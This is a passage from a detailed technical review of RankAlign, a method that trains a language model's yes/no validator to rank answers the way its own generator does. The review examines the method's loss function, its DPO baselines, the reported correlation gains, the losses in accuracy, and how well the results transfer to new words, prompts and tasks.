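loss = −log σ( β [ log ( p(Yes | preferred) / p_ref(Yes | preferred) ) − log ( p(Yes | other) / p_ref(Yes | other) ) ] )

In the worked example, the reference log-probabilities would be the starting values, −0.9 and −0.2. Both ratios are 1 at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69, whether or not the order is right. If training then moves the two scores to −0.7 and −0.4, the loss with the reference term drops to 0.51, even though the validator still prefers the wrong answer. The original RankAlign loss would be 0.85, higher than for two equal scores. With the reference term, the loss depends on how far the scores have moved in the right direction, while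 the original loss depends on whether they have reached the right order.

The reference term does not determine the verdict either. With that term included, the loss is 0.14 whether the scores move to −0.3 and −1.5 or to −3.3 and −4.5.

The variant also lacks the theoretical justification that Rafailov and colleagues gave for DPO, because its two prompts have different constants Z, which do not cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. It could still work in practice, and it clearly helped in some cases, but Rodriguez and colleagues judged its overall effect to be neutral to negative.

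The two methods share a weakness because both depend only on a difference. The DPO loss can fall even if both completions become less probable, as long as the preferred one falls less. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred completion becomes less probable while the loss falls steadily. The paper notes that this isn't always harmful, but its experiments include severe cases with one prompt and single-word completions. When the two completions were similar in meaning, the words that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that displacement also occurs on held-out test data.

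In the worked example, p(Yes) for the preferred answer falls from 0.41 to 0.04, which is the same kind of failure. For a validator, though, the lost probability almost certainly goes to No, because Yes and No take up nearly all of the probability. A large drop in Yes therefore produces a No. These DPO results don't show how often this happens with RankAlign, because they concern two completions rather than two prompts, but they make it reasonable to check for it.

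### DPO as a baseline, and two confusing labels

Rodriguez and colleagues also used ordinary DPO to make the generator and validator agree. One baseline trains the validator. For each validator prompt, the preferred completion is Yes if the generator's log-odds for the answer are above the dataset average, and No otherwise.

This gives the validator an explicit verdict to learn, but the verdict depends on an arbitrary cut-off. On TriviaQA, every answer is correct, yet the validator would be trained to say No to all those with below-average generator scores. RankAlign needs no cut-off, but without one it doesn't teach the validator where acceptance should begin.

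The other baseline trains the generator. It takes two answers to the same generator prompt and prefers the one with the higher validator score.

In the method names, V2G stands for validator-to-generator and G2V for generator-to-validator. Rodriguez and colleagues use these labels in opposite ways for DPO and for their ranking methods, so the table shows which role each method trains.

| Method | Role that training changes | Role that supplies the preferences |
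|---|---|---|
| DPO-V2G | Validator | Generator |
| DPO-G2V | Generator | Validator |
| RankAlign, also labelled Ranking G2V | Validator | Generator |
| RankAlign-V2G, also labelled Ranking V2G | Generator | Validator |

The DPO baseline to compare with RankAlign is therefore DPO-V2G, since both train the validator to follow the generator.

The two DPO rows in the paper's list of training-set sizes appear to be swapped. For TriviaQA and LAMBADA, the list gives sizes for DPO-G2V but not DPO-V2G, while the paper reports results only for DPO-V2G. The results are probably labeled correctly, because DPO-G2V needs two different answers to the same prompt, and these datasets supply only correct answers, typically one per prompt.

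## Does training the validator on rankings close the gap?

RankAlign raised the correlation between generator and validator in every case that Rodriguez and colleagues tested. They trained a separate copy of the model for each task and tested it on held-out examples of that task. They used all four tasks for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, but only SWORDS and TriviaQA, the two that are harder for models without instruction tuning, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each of the ten resulting models for two passes over its training pairs.

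The researchers compared RankAlign with four baselines: their own version of consistency fine-tuning, the two forms of DPO, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator to produce the dataset's correct answers and the validator to answer Yes to them. The table gives the log-odds correlation before training, after training with the best baseline, and after training with RankAlign.

| Task | Model | Before | Best baseline | RankAlign |
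|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Gemma-2-2B | 76.4 | 86.7 (supervised) | 94.2 |
| Categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 78.5 | 88.6 (supervised) | 95.0 |
| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 58.4 | 58.6 (supervised) | 76.6 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8 | 71.7 (DPO-V2G) | 80.0 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.7 | 52.3 (DPO-G2V) | 65.3 |
| LAMBADA (correct answers only) | Gemma-2-2B | 6.1 | 17.1 (consistency) | 60.0 |
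| LAMBADA (correct answers only) | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 39.3 (DPO-V2G) | 54.4 |
| TriviaQA (correct answers only) | Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 | 20.1 (consistency) | 56.8 |
| TriviaQA (correct answers only) | Llama-3.2-3B | 13.0 | 52.6 (DPO-V2G) | 70.0 |
| TriviaQA (correct answers only) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.3 | 40.4 (consistency) | 65.4 |

The separate correlations for correct and incorrect answers are the best evidence that RankAlign works as intended, because they show that the validator learned much of the generator's order within each group. On categories, supervised fine-tuning raised Gemma's overall correlation but lowered the correlation among correct answers from 54.8 to 40.0. RankAlign raised that correlation to 87.5, and the one among incorrect answers from 45.1 to 89.0. On SWORDS, RankAlign raised the correlation among correct answers from 32.8 to 67.6 and the one among incorrect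 answers from 36.5 to 60.4.

RankAlign's margin over the baselines is less certain, because one baseline, DPO-V2G, failed on Gemma. Like RankAlign, it trains the validator to follow the generator, but on SWORDS it left Gemma with a correlation of −1.8 and a validator no better than chance. On LAMBADA the correlation was −41.8, so the validator tended to rank answers in the opposite order to the generator. The same method worked well on Llama-3.2-3B, with correlations of 71.7 on SWORDS and 39.3 on LAMBADA. Such different results on two similar models suggest that the baseline was unstable or poorly tuned. Llama therefore gives the fairer comparison, and there RankAlign beat the best baseline by 6 to 17 points, depending on the task.

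The methods also used different amounts of training data. On SWORDS, Gemma was trained on 3,919 pairs with RankAlign but only 1,052 examples with supervised fine-tuning. This difference doesn't explain the results in general, though, because on LAMBADA RankAlign performed much better with 779 pairs than supervised fine-tuning did with 8,306 examples.

### The 31.8% figure

In their results, Rodriguez and colleagues report that RankAlign raises correlation by an average of 31.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Their abstract says that it closes the gap by 31.8% on average, which could easily be misread as removing about a third of the gap.

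The paper presents this figure as an average across models, but the ten gains in the table average 33.4. The four gains for Gemma (17.8, 18.2, 53.9 and 37.4) average 31.8, so the figure probably covers only that model. The difference hardly matters, and the paper isn't entirely consistent about the gains. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the main results imply a gain of 57.0, but a later comparison of tasks gives 50.7.

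If the gap is the distance to a perfect correlation of 100, RankAlign closed more of it than the headline figure suggests. For Gemma, it closed 75% of the gap on categories, 44% on SWORDS, 57% on LAMBADA and 46% on TriviaQA. The average over all ten cases is 56%.

These averages don't mean much, because they combine two kinds of correlation. The gains were 16 to 26 points on the tasks with right and wrong answers, and 37 to 57 points on LAMBADA and TriviaQA, where every answer is correct. Most of the average gain therefore comes from reducing the milder fault, disagreement over which correct answers deserve more confidence.

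### Losses in accuracy

Rodriguez and colleagues say RankAlign causes "only mild degradation on task accuracy". The next table gives the figures before and after training. The third and fourth columns are for the validator, and the last two are for the generator.

| Task | Model | Validator AUROC | Correct answers accepted | Accuracy at rank 100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Gemma-2-2B | 97.0 → 93.5 | – | 83.7 → 83.8 | 19.4 → 22.1 |
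| Categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 95.9 → 93.5 | – | 84.7 → 83.9 | 9.7 → 8.7 |
| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 86.1 → 87.0 | – | 77.7 → 51.1 | 17.9 → 0.02 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 81.6 → 89.7 | – | 76.2 → 51.6 | 23.6 → 0.2 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 81.6 → 88.7 | – | 75.4 → 75.1 | 15.4 → 11.7 |
| LAMBADA | Gemma-2-2B | – | 90.8 → 67.7 | 99.3 → 94.8 | 79.0 → 52.9 |
| LAMBADA | Llama-3.2-3B | – | 84.6 → 78.8 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 80.5 → 78.5 |
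| TriviaQA | Gemma-2-2B | – | 63.7 → 39.8 | 88.6 → 44.5 | 52.8 → 9.6 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | – | 100 → 5.0 | 86.8 → 86.0 | 47.3 → 47.6 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | – | 64.3 → 0.0 | 92.2 → 91.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |

"Mild" is a fair description of the decline on the categories task, but Gemma's validator still more than doubled its errors, from putting 3.0% of right-wrong pairs in the wrong order to 6.5%. It was already very good at this task and had little to learn from a generator that often gives correct answers a low score.

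On SWORDS, the validator's AUROC rose by about 8 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 7 in the Instruct model, which suggests that the generator had information about synonyms that the validator wasn't using. The pairwise loss may not be the cause, since DPO-V2G raised the two models' AUROC almost as much, to 89.5% and 87.6%.

However, the generator's performance on SWORDS collapsed in both base models. Gemma's mean reciprocal rank was 0.02, the score it would get if it ranked every correct word about 5,000th. Its accuracy was 51.1%, but half the candidates are wrong, and the generator is counted as correct when it leaves those out of its top 100. Since it left out nearly all of them, that accuracy implies that only about 2% of the correct words were still in the top 100. A user who asked this model for a synonym would almost never get a correct one as the first suggestion.

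Rodriguez and colleagues report the loss without explaining it. The cause may be that the two SWORDS prompts are too similar. Both quote the sentence and draw attention to the same word in almost identical language, so training the model to say Yes or No after one could change what it says after the other. The damage seems to be local, because the Gemma model trained on SWORDS was still 85.1% accurate as a generator on categories. But similar prompts can't fully explain the loss, because Gemma's generator also lost half its accuracy on TriviaQA, where the prompts have less wording in common.

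Other work has also found that training a model as a verifier damaged its ability to generate. *V-STaR* (2024) used DPO to train a model to verify solutions to problems, then tested the same model at solving them. The model began to get worse at solving problems after a small number of training updates, while its usefulness for choosing the best of 64 solutions rose sharply within 2,000 updates. The comparison with RankAlign is loose because *V-STaR* used a different loss. The damage also mattered less for *V-STaR*, which uses a separate model to write the solutions, whereas a developer who uses RankAlign to get one consistent model presumably wants to keep generating with it.

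Counting accuracy also changes the comparison with the baselines. On SWORDS, DPO-V2G gave Llama-3.2-3B a correlation of 71.7, compared with 80.0 for RankAlign, but its validator was about as accurate as RankAlign's and its generator kept an accuracy of 75.4%. On TriviaQA, DPO-V2G reached a correlation of 52.6, compared with 70.0 for RankAlign, but its validator still accepted 72.7% of the correct answers, while RankAlign's accepted 5.0%. RankAlign had the highest correlation in both cases, but most developers would probably prefer the DPO model.

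### A consistent validator that says No

The generator's losses were uneven, and the Instruct model was largely unaffected. The validator's decline was more consistent. In all five models trained on LAMBADA or TriviaQA, it accepted fewer correct answers after training, with drops ranging from 6 to 95 points.

The likely cause is RankAlign's loss, which rewards the right order whether or not the validator accepts either answer.

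The original complaint about these models was that they contradict themselves, as Gemma does about olives. By that standard, training made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse on TriviaQA. Its generator was almost as good as before, and with a mean reciprocal rank of 52.8, it still often ranked the start of the right answer at or near the top. But its validator now rejected every right answer in the test set, up from 36% before training. So when the model answers one of those questions correctly and is then asked to check the answer, it will presumably say No.

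The change was even larger for Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, its validator accepted every correct answer, so the model had no contradictions of this kind. After training, the validator rejected 95% of the correct answers, while the correlation rose from 13.0 to 70.0.

Rodriguez and colleagues call the degradation mild when discussing the generator's losses on TriviaQA and LAMBADA, but they don't discuss the drop in acceptance. They also don't give agreement rates for RankAlign, which would have shown how often each trained model accepts its own answers. In a 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues, including two from the earlier paper, were more critical, writing that approaches like the earlier one risk the "suppression of correct responses".

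The results on categories and SWORDS can't show whether the same thing happened there, because the only measure of the validator was AUROC, which doesn't change when all the scores shift together. Even with a correlation of 94.2 on categories, Gemma's validator could rank the pair of olives and fruit near the top after training and still answer No when asked whether olives are fruit.

### Moving the threshold

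If the only problem is that all the scores have fallen, a developer could correct it without more training. The developer would lower the cut-off for accepting an answer from log-odds of zero to, for example, a value that 95% of known correct answers exceed.

Choosing a new threshold would probably work on categories and SWORDS. The validators there still have an AUROC of at least 87%, so some threshold should separate most right answers from most wrong ones, even if the scores have shifted. For the two Llama models on SWORDS, a suitable threshold could make the validator better than the original.

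On TriviaQA there is no such assurance, because the test set has no wrong answers. Training spread out the scores of the correct answers, and the lower ones may overlap with the scores of wrong answers. Suppose the correct answers had log-odds between 3 and 5 before training and the wrong ones around −3. If training moved the correct answers to between −9 and −1 and the wrong ones to −6, a threshold low enough to accept all the correct answers would accept the wrong ones too.

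Rodriguez and colleagues could have checked this. For another experiment, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write wrong answers to the TriviaQA questions and wrong endings for the LAMBADA passages. They used these answers for training but tested the resulting models only on correct ones.

No threshold can correct a wrong ranking. In the noble-gas example, the generator ranked nitrogen above oganesson. If a validator copied that order, any threshold that accepted oganesson would also accept nitrogen. The better RankAlign works, the more the validator takes on the generator's preference for common answers. This may be part of why AUROC fell on categories, where the original validator ranked answers more accurately.

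A threshold also has to suit the task. After the same kind of training, Llama-3.2-3B accepted 78.8% of the correct answers on LAMBADA and 5.0% on TriviaQA, so its scores moved by very different amounts. A developer would need labelled examples to set a threshold for each new use. Someone who asks the model a question in a chat can't set a threshold and will read "No".

### Adding a reference model

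Rodriguez and colleagues judged the overall effect of adding a DPO-style reference term to be "neutral to negative". These are the results without and with the term:

| Task | Model | Correlation | Accuracy at rank 100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Gemma-2-2B | 94.2 → 93.1 | 83.8 → 84.3 | 22.1 → 17.8 |
| Categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0 → 95.0 | 83.9 → 83.8 | 8.7 → 10.4 |
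| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 76.6 → 75.4 | 51.1 → 49.9 | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 → 80.5 | 51.6 → 51.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| LAMBADA | Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 → 63.0 | 94.8 → 99.8 | 52.9 → 67.3 |
| LAMBADA | Llama-3.2-3B | 54.4 → 60.8 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 78.5 → 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-2-2B | 56.8 → 67.5 | 44.5 → 86.0 | 9.6 → 45.4 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0 → 67.4 | 86.0 → 85.5 | 47.6 → 33.2 |

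"Neutral on categories and SWORDS, mostly helpful elsewhere" describes these figures better than "neutral to negative." The correlation rose by about 2 points on average, and the term restored most of the generator's loss for Gemma on TriviaQA. The clearest loss was in Llama's mean reciprocal rank on TriviaQA, which fell from 47.6 to 33.2.

The generator's collapse on SWORDS occurred in both base models, with and without the reference term, so it is probably a consistent effect of training on that task with those prompts. The collapse on TriviaQA occurred only in Gemma, and only without the term. It could be a fault that the reference term prevents, or it could be one training run that went badly. We can't tell which, because the paper gives a single figure for each setting and no measure of how much results vary between runs.

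The researchers don't report how many correct answers the validators trained with the reference term accepted. This would be the most useful thing to know about the variant, because accepting too few correct answers was the most serious problem on TriviaQA. In theory, the reference term shouldn't prevent that problem.

### Small models and short answers

The three models have between two and three billion parameters, which was already small in 2025. A larger model might keep its generator and validator more separate, so training one would harm the other less. It might also start with a better validator and so gain less from training it to follow the generator. The experiments can't show whether either is true.

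All the answers were short, and the generator's score counts only the first token. This matters more for training than for measurement. If the right answer to a trivia question is a band whose name begins with "The", the score mostly reflects how likely the model is to begin its reply with "The". RankAlign then trains the validator to be more confident in that answer than in one with a rarer first word. The validator reads the whole answer, so some of what it learns to copy is unrelated to whether the answer is right, but copying it still raises the correlation.

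No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The nearest thing to a replication is in the 2026 paper, where Rodriguez and colleagues reimplemented RankAlign as a baseline. They tested three larger models (Gemma-2-9b-it, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31b-it) on following instructions, coding and naming members of categories. They also measured correlation differently, calculating it within each prompt and correcting generator scores for frequency.

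The correlation rose in five of the six combinations of task and model. On coding with Qwen it went from 30.4 to 69.5, and on categories with Gemma-2-9b-it from 48.0 to 75.2. It fell only for Gemma-2-9b-it on instructions, from 35.5 to 29.9, and the validator's AUROC there fell from 78.4% to 70.5%. Standard errors on that task are several points, so the fall in correlation could easily be due to chance. None of the validators began to reject everything, and their accuracy at threshold 0 changed by between −8 and +9 points.

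The re-run may have tested a different method, which would make its results less reassuring about the threshold problem than they look. The 2026 paper doesn't specify whether its RankAlign baseline trained the validator to follow the generator or the reverse, and the results look more like the reverse. On categories with Gemma-2-9b-it, the generator's AUROC rose from 81.2% to 91.6% while the validator's stayed at about 95%. On coding with Qwen, the generator's rose from 65.7% to 90.2% and the validator's by less than 2 points. If the validator had been trained to follow a less accurate generator, its accuracy would more likely have moved towards the generator's, as it did on categories in 2025. The re-run therefore supports training on ranked pairs, in larger models and with longer answers, but it is weak evidence that a validator trained to follow its generator would still accept correct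 answers.

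## Do the gains transfer to other tasks?

So far, every RankAlign model has been tested on new examples of the task it was trained on, with the same prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues also write in their abstract that the method "generalizes well to out-of-domain tasks and lexical items". Their evidence is good for new words, fairly good for new prompts, and mixed for new tasks, where the average change in correlation is almost exactly zero.

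### New words

The categories dataset has only 44 categories, so a random split puts most of them in both the training and test sets. A validator could then do well by learning which category names the generator tends to score highly, without learning anything about the generator's ranking in general.

Rodriguez and colleagues made two stricter splits to rule this out. In the first, they picked ten categories by hand, including jewellery, vehicles and musical instruments, and used them only for testing. In the second, they also kept the training and test objects separate. They treated the dataset as a network with lines joining objects to candidate categories, then divided it with the Kernighan-Lin algorithm, which cuts a network in two while breaking as few lines as possible. They trained the model on 2,676 pairs from one part and tested it on 419 from the other. This split has about 900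 fewer pairs than the others, presumably because pairs that straddled the cut had to be dropped.

These are the correlations for Gemma-2-2B:

| Split | Method | All examples | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Before training | 76.4 | 54.8 | 45.1 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| | RankAlign | 94.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| New categories | Before training | 81.8 | 60.4 | 67.3 |
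| | Supervised fine-tuning | 85.0 | 68.9 | 60.1 |
| | RankAlign | 92.3 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| New categories and objects | Before training | 75.9 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2 | 4.0 | 56.4 |
| | RankAlign | 93.3 | 85.5 | 86.9 |

RankAlign did nearly as well when the training and test sets shared no words as it did on the random split. The correlations within the correct and incorrect groups also persisted, so the validator can't have memorised which words to favour.

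The validator may still have learned a shortcut. Generators score common words higher partly because they are common, so a validator could match some of the generator's order just by becoming more confident about common category names. This shortcut would work equally well on words outside the training set. Repeating the test with frequency-corrected generator scores would show how much of the gain depends on it. The paper also doesn't report accuracy on the two stricter splits, so it is unknown whether the validator got worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on new words.

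### New prompts

RankAlign trains with one generator template and one validator template. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the trained Gemma model on categories with three other pairs of templates. The first pair lightly rewords the training templates ("bees are a kind of" and "Is it the case that bees are insects?"). The other two are the more unusual pairs that had lowered the untrained model's correlation.

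| Prompts | All, before | All, after | Correct, before | Correct, after | Incorrect, before | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 76.4 | 94.2 | 54.8 | 87.5 | 45.1 | 89.0 |
| "Is it the case that" | 78.0 | 92.0 | 51.9 | 84.0 | 50.7 | 82.9 |
| "I love bees and other" | 68.4 | 80.3 | 22.8 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 66.8 |
| "Contrary to appearances" | 53.6 | 76.6 | 21.8 | 57.0 | 21.0 | 64.5 |

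Training helped with every pair, and the largest gain, 23 points, came with the most unusual wording. But the trained model scored 76.6 there, no better than the untrained model with the ordinary prompts. A developer who had closed most of the gap with one wording would still see much of it with another.

Part of the drop may be unavoidable. A new generator prompt changes how the generator ranks answers, so even a validator that had learned the old ranking perfectly would no longer match the generator. Because the generator and validator templates changed together each time, the results don't show whether the validator failed to carry over what it had learned or the generator's ranking changed.

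### From correct answers to incorrect ones

Many question-answering datasets contain only correct answers, so it would be convenient if training on correct answers alone also improved the ranking of incorrect ones. Rodriguez and colleagues retrained both base models on only the correct examples from categories and SWORDS. The table compares the correlation among incorrect answers before training, after this restricted training, and after normal training.

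| Task | Model | Before | Trained on correct answers only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Gemma-2-2B | 45.1 | 71.4 | 89.0 |
| Categories | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 72.4 | 90.2 |
| SWORDS | Gemma-2-2B | 36.5 | 53.0 | 60.4 |
| SWORDS | Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 56.9 | 64.2 |

Restricted training produced between 60% and 77% of the normal gain, although the model saw no wrong answers in training. Among correct answers, restricted training did about as well as normal training. The largest shortfall was 5.5 points, for Gemma on categories.

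The paper reports only these correlations within each group, though. A validator could rank the answers within each group as the generator does and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The overall correlation or the AUROC would have shown this, but the paper gives neither.

### New tasks

In the hardest test, Rodriguez and colleagues took each model trained on one task and measured its correlation on the other three. They count transfer as successful if the correlation is higher than the untrained model's. The table gives the change in correlation, in points. Column headings give the training task and the model, and figures in brackets are for tests on the training task itself.

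| Tested on | Categories, Gemma | Categories, Llama | SWORDS, Gemma | SWORDS, Llama | LAMBADA, Gemma | LAMBADA, Llama | TriviaQA, Gemma | TriviaQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, all | (17.8) | (16.5) | 4.5 | 6.5 | −6.8 | −0.6 | −20.3 | −0.3 |
| Categories, correct | (32.7) | (33.2) | 18.3 | 9.2 | −8.7 | −2.8 | −12.7 | 3.9 |
| Categories, incorrect | (43.9) | (46.1) | 12.8 | 21.6 | −12.3 | −0.2 | −19.4 | 7.5 |
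| SWORDS, all | 13.4 | 11.8 | (18.2) | (26.2) | −26.5 | −5.7 | −18.6 | 15.3 |
| SWORDS, correct | 19.1 | 14.4 | (34.8) | (40.8) | −15.6 | −5.2 | −2.2 | 22.4 |
| SWORDS, incorrect | 14.4 | 10.6 | (23.9) | (31.7) | −20.9 | −3.6 | −18.3 | 13.3 |
| LAMBADA, correct | −10.9 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.6 | (57.8) | (45.2) | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| TriviaQA, correct | 19.7 | 11.9 | 17.6 | 14.6 | −21.4 | −15.5 | (37.4) | (50.7) |

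The table contains 24 cross-task results, counting the correlation among correct answers for LAMBADA and TriviaQA and the overall correlation for the other tasks. The correlation rose in 13 of them. It rose in 11 of 12 after training on categories or SWORDS, the two tasks about word meaning, but in only 2 of 6 after training on TriviaQA and none of 6 after training on LAMBADA. The gains and losses nearly cancel, with an average change of −0.05 points.

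Several of these changes, such as 0.5 and −0.6, are too small to count as gains or losses, because the paper's own figures for the same experiment can differ by more than that. The in-domain gains in this table differ from the paper's main results by about four points for Gemma on LAMBADA and six for Llama on TriviaQA. Of the changes at least as large as that six-point difference, nine are gains and seven are losses.

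The gains after training on word meaning are still impressive. Teaching Gemma's validator to rank categories as its generator does raised the correlation on trivia questions by nearly 20 points, although the two tasks differ in subject and format. Some of what the validator learns about following the generator seems to carry over. Little transferred to or from LAMBADA, possibly because its validator prompt asks for a prediction, whether a word is the most likely one to come next, while the other three ask whether something is true or means the same.

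Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that training on LAMBADA and TriviaQA transfers poorly in Gemma, but write that it does transfer in Llama. Their table supports the Llama claim for only one combination, TriviaQA to SWORDS. Llama's other five overall changes after training on these tasks are all negative, though three are tiny. Of these five, TriviaQA to categories comes closest to supporting the claim. The correlation there rose slightly within both the correct and the incorrect group but fell by 0.3 overall, which suggests the validator was separating right answers from wrong ones a little less sharply.

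### Why some training tasks transfer badly

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that LAMBADA and TriviaQA are harder and "less targeted", which makes it difficult to change the model systematically. A trivia dataset covers many subjects, while the categories task repeats one relation thousands of times.

Another possible explanation is that LAMBADA and TriviaQA have no wrong answers to learn from. The researchers tested this by retraining on an even mix of right answers and wrong ones written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found "minimal performance gains". I am not convinced that this rules the explanation out. They give no figures, and their appendix describes evaluating the new models on the original LAMBADA and TriviaQA test sets. If those were the only tests, they measured performance on the training task, and we still don't know whether wrong answers improve transfer. A cleaner test would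 be to take the existing models trained on only the correct examples from categories and evaluate them on SWORDS and TriviaQA. This would show whether a task that normally transfers well stops doing so when its wrong answers are removed.

The number of training pairs is a poor explanation. LAMBADA supplied few pairs for Gemma, but TriviaQA supplied 3,753, more than categories did.

Damage to the model may also explain the cross-task losses. Training on TriviaQA and LAMBADA badly hurt Gemma's generator on those tasks but left Llama's almost intact, and Gemma also had the larger cross-task losses. The training may have disrupted Gemma's scores more widely, lowering the correlation on other tasks as a side effect. SWORDS is a counterexample, since training on it severely damaged both models' generators on SWORDS but still transferred well. Adding a reference model to the loss restored most of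 Gemma's generator performance on TriviaQA, so if damage is the cause, the version with a reference model should transfer better. The paper reports no cross-task results for that version.

### Accuracy after the move

A higher correlation on a new task is worth little if the validator has become less accurate there. The paper gives full accuracy figures for one move, from SWORDS to categories:

| Model | Trained on SWORDS with | Correlation | Validator AUROC | Generator accuracy at rank 100 |
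|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No training | 76.4 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| | Consistency fine-tuning | 76.6 | 97.1 | 83.6 |
| | DPO-V2G | 59.6 | 86.2 | 83.8 |
| | RankAlign | 80.9 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No training | 78.5 | 95.9 | 84.7 |
| | Consistency fine-tuning | 78.5 | 96.1 | 83.6 |
| | DPO-V2G | 82.1 | 96.1 | 85.5 |
| | RankAlign | 85.0 | 96.1 | 85.3 |

Llama's correlation improves with no loss of accuracy. Gemma's validator became less accurate, although Rodriguez and colleagues describe accuracy in both models as similar to or higher than before. The validator's AUROC fell by 5.5 points to 91.5%, below the 93.5% of the Gemma model trained directly on categories. It now puts 8.5% of right-wrong pairs in the wrong order, up from 3.0%. A gain of 4.5 points in correlation doesn't seem worth that loss.

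Only correlations are available for the other transfers between tasks. Nobody has reported whether the Llama model that learned to reject nearly every correct trivia answer also rejects correct answers about categories or synonyms. A validator that outputs No for everything could still produce the 15.3-point rise on SWORDS.

### Consistency fine-tuning on new questions

Li and colleagues also tested whether their method carries over to new material. They trained Alpaca-30B on one set of questions and measured its agreement rate on another:

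| Training material | Test material | Before training | Trained on unfiltered answers | Consistency fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 71.4 | 68.3 | 86.1 |
| 40 writing styles | 12 other styles | 65.9 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Harmful questions on 5 topics | 5 other topics | 75.3 | 75.7 | 89.9 |

The share of contradictions fell by at least half in each case. Training without the filter had little or no effect, so the improvement again depends on the filter.

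However, these new tasks are similar to the training tasks. Natural Questions is another collection of factual questions, built from what people typed into Google, and the validator again chooses between two answers. The harmful questions used for training cover topics such as race and the law, and those used for testing cover topics such as the economy and the environment. Li and colleagues call the new writing styles "unseen tasks", but the prompt is the same except for one adjective, and several test styles are close to a training style. The model was trained on "inspirational", "witty" and "optimistic" and tested on "motivational", "humorous" and "positive". The paper is also inconsistent about which styles were new, since the main text gives "exaggerated" as an example of an unseen style but the appendix lists it among the 40 used for training.

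Alpaca-30B's starting consistency on harmful questions is also unexpectedly high. Its generator and validator responses agree 75.3% of the time here before the training, compared with only 51.6% in the main experiments. The new topics may be easier to answer consistently. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference or report accuracy on any of the new material.

All three tests resemble RankAlign's test on new words more than its test of transfer from LAMBADA to TriviaQA. Nobody has tested whether training a model to be consistent on trivia makes it more consistent at arithmetic.

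The three positive results for consistency fine-tuning don't show that it transfers better than RankAlign. Its results are agreement rates and RankAlign's are correlations, so a point on one can't be compared with a point on the other. Li and colleagues also used a model at least ten times larger. Both methods were measured by correlation when models trained on SWORDS were tested on categories, and there consistency fine-tuning changed the correlation by 0.2 points in Gemma and not at all in Llama. But Rodriguez and colleagues used a modified version of the method as their baseline, and it had lowered the correlation on SWORDS itself, so there was no gain to transfer.

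### FLORA's held-out tests

FLORA, the successor to RankAlign that trains the generator instead, has not been tested across tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues trained and tested it separately on three tasks, always testing on new prompts. For instruction following, they trained on 79 prompts and tested on 20. For coding, they held out 82 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of Python exercises. For categories, they tested on ten from a 1975 psychology experiment by Eleanor Rosch and trained on others, after manually removing any that overlapped.

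These are reasonable tests of whether FLORA learns more than its training prompts, and the one on categories resembles RankAlign's split with new categories. But no model trained to rank emails by whether they follow instructions was tested on ranking Python programs, so FLORA's gains are not yet evidence of the kind of transfer that RankAlign attempted.

### Verifiers trained in other ways

Researchers have studied transfer more often for verifiers that learn from correctness labels than for validators that learn from a generator. The results for these verifiers are similarly uneven.

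*LiLaVe* is a small verifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) reports that a version trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, had an AUROC of 84% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 87% on simple linear equations. A version trained on MATH had an AUROC of 72% on GSM8K and 53% on the equations, barely above chance. So even within mathematics, transfer depended heavily on the training set, and the verifier trained on the harder set transferred worse. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' suggestion about difficulty, though one pair of datasets can't establish it.

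The losses can be large when a verifier is transferred between subjects. *SIFT* (2026), which trains a verifier for written chains of reasoning, reports an AUROC of 75% to 78% on the subject it was trained on. This dropped to 60% to 61% when the verifier was transferred between school mathematics and common-sense questions, and was hardly better between the two mathematics datasets. The paper calls this strong generalisation, but the verifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

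Other results are more encouraging. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) studied process reward models, which score a solution step by step. Models trained on mathematics were about as useful for choosing between programs as those trained on code. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used only mathematics problems to train a model to state calibrated confidence, then tested it on SimpleQA, a difficult factual quiz. The model got very few answers right, but its confidence was much better calibrated than before. Calibration transferred less well in a second version, which took its confidence from a value estimate learned during training.

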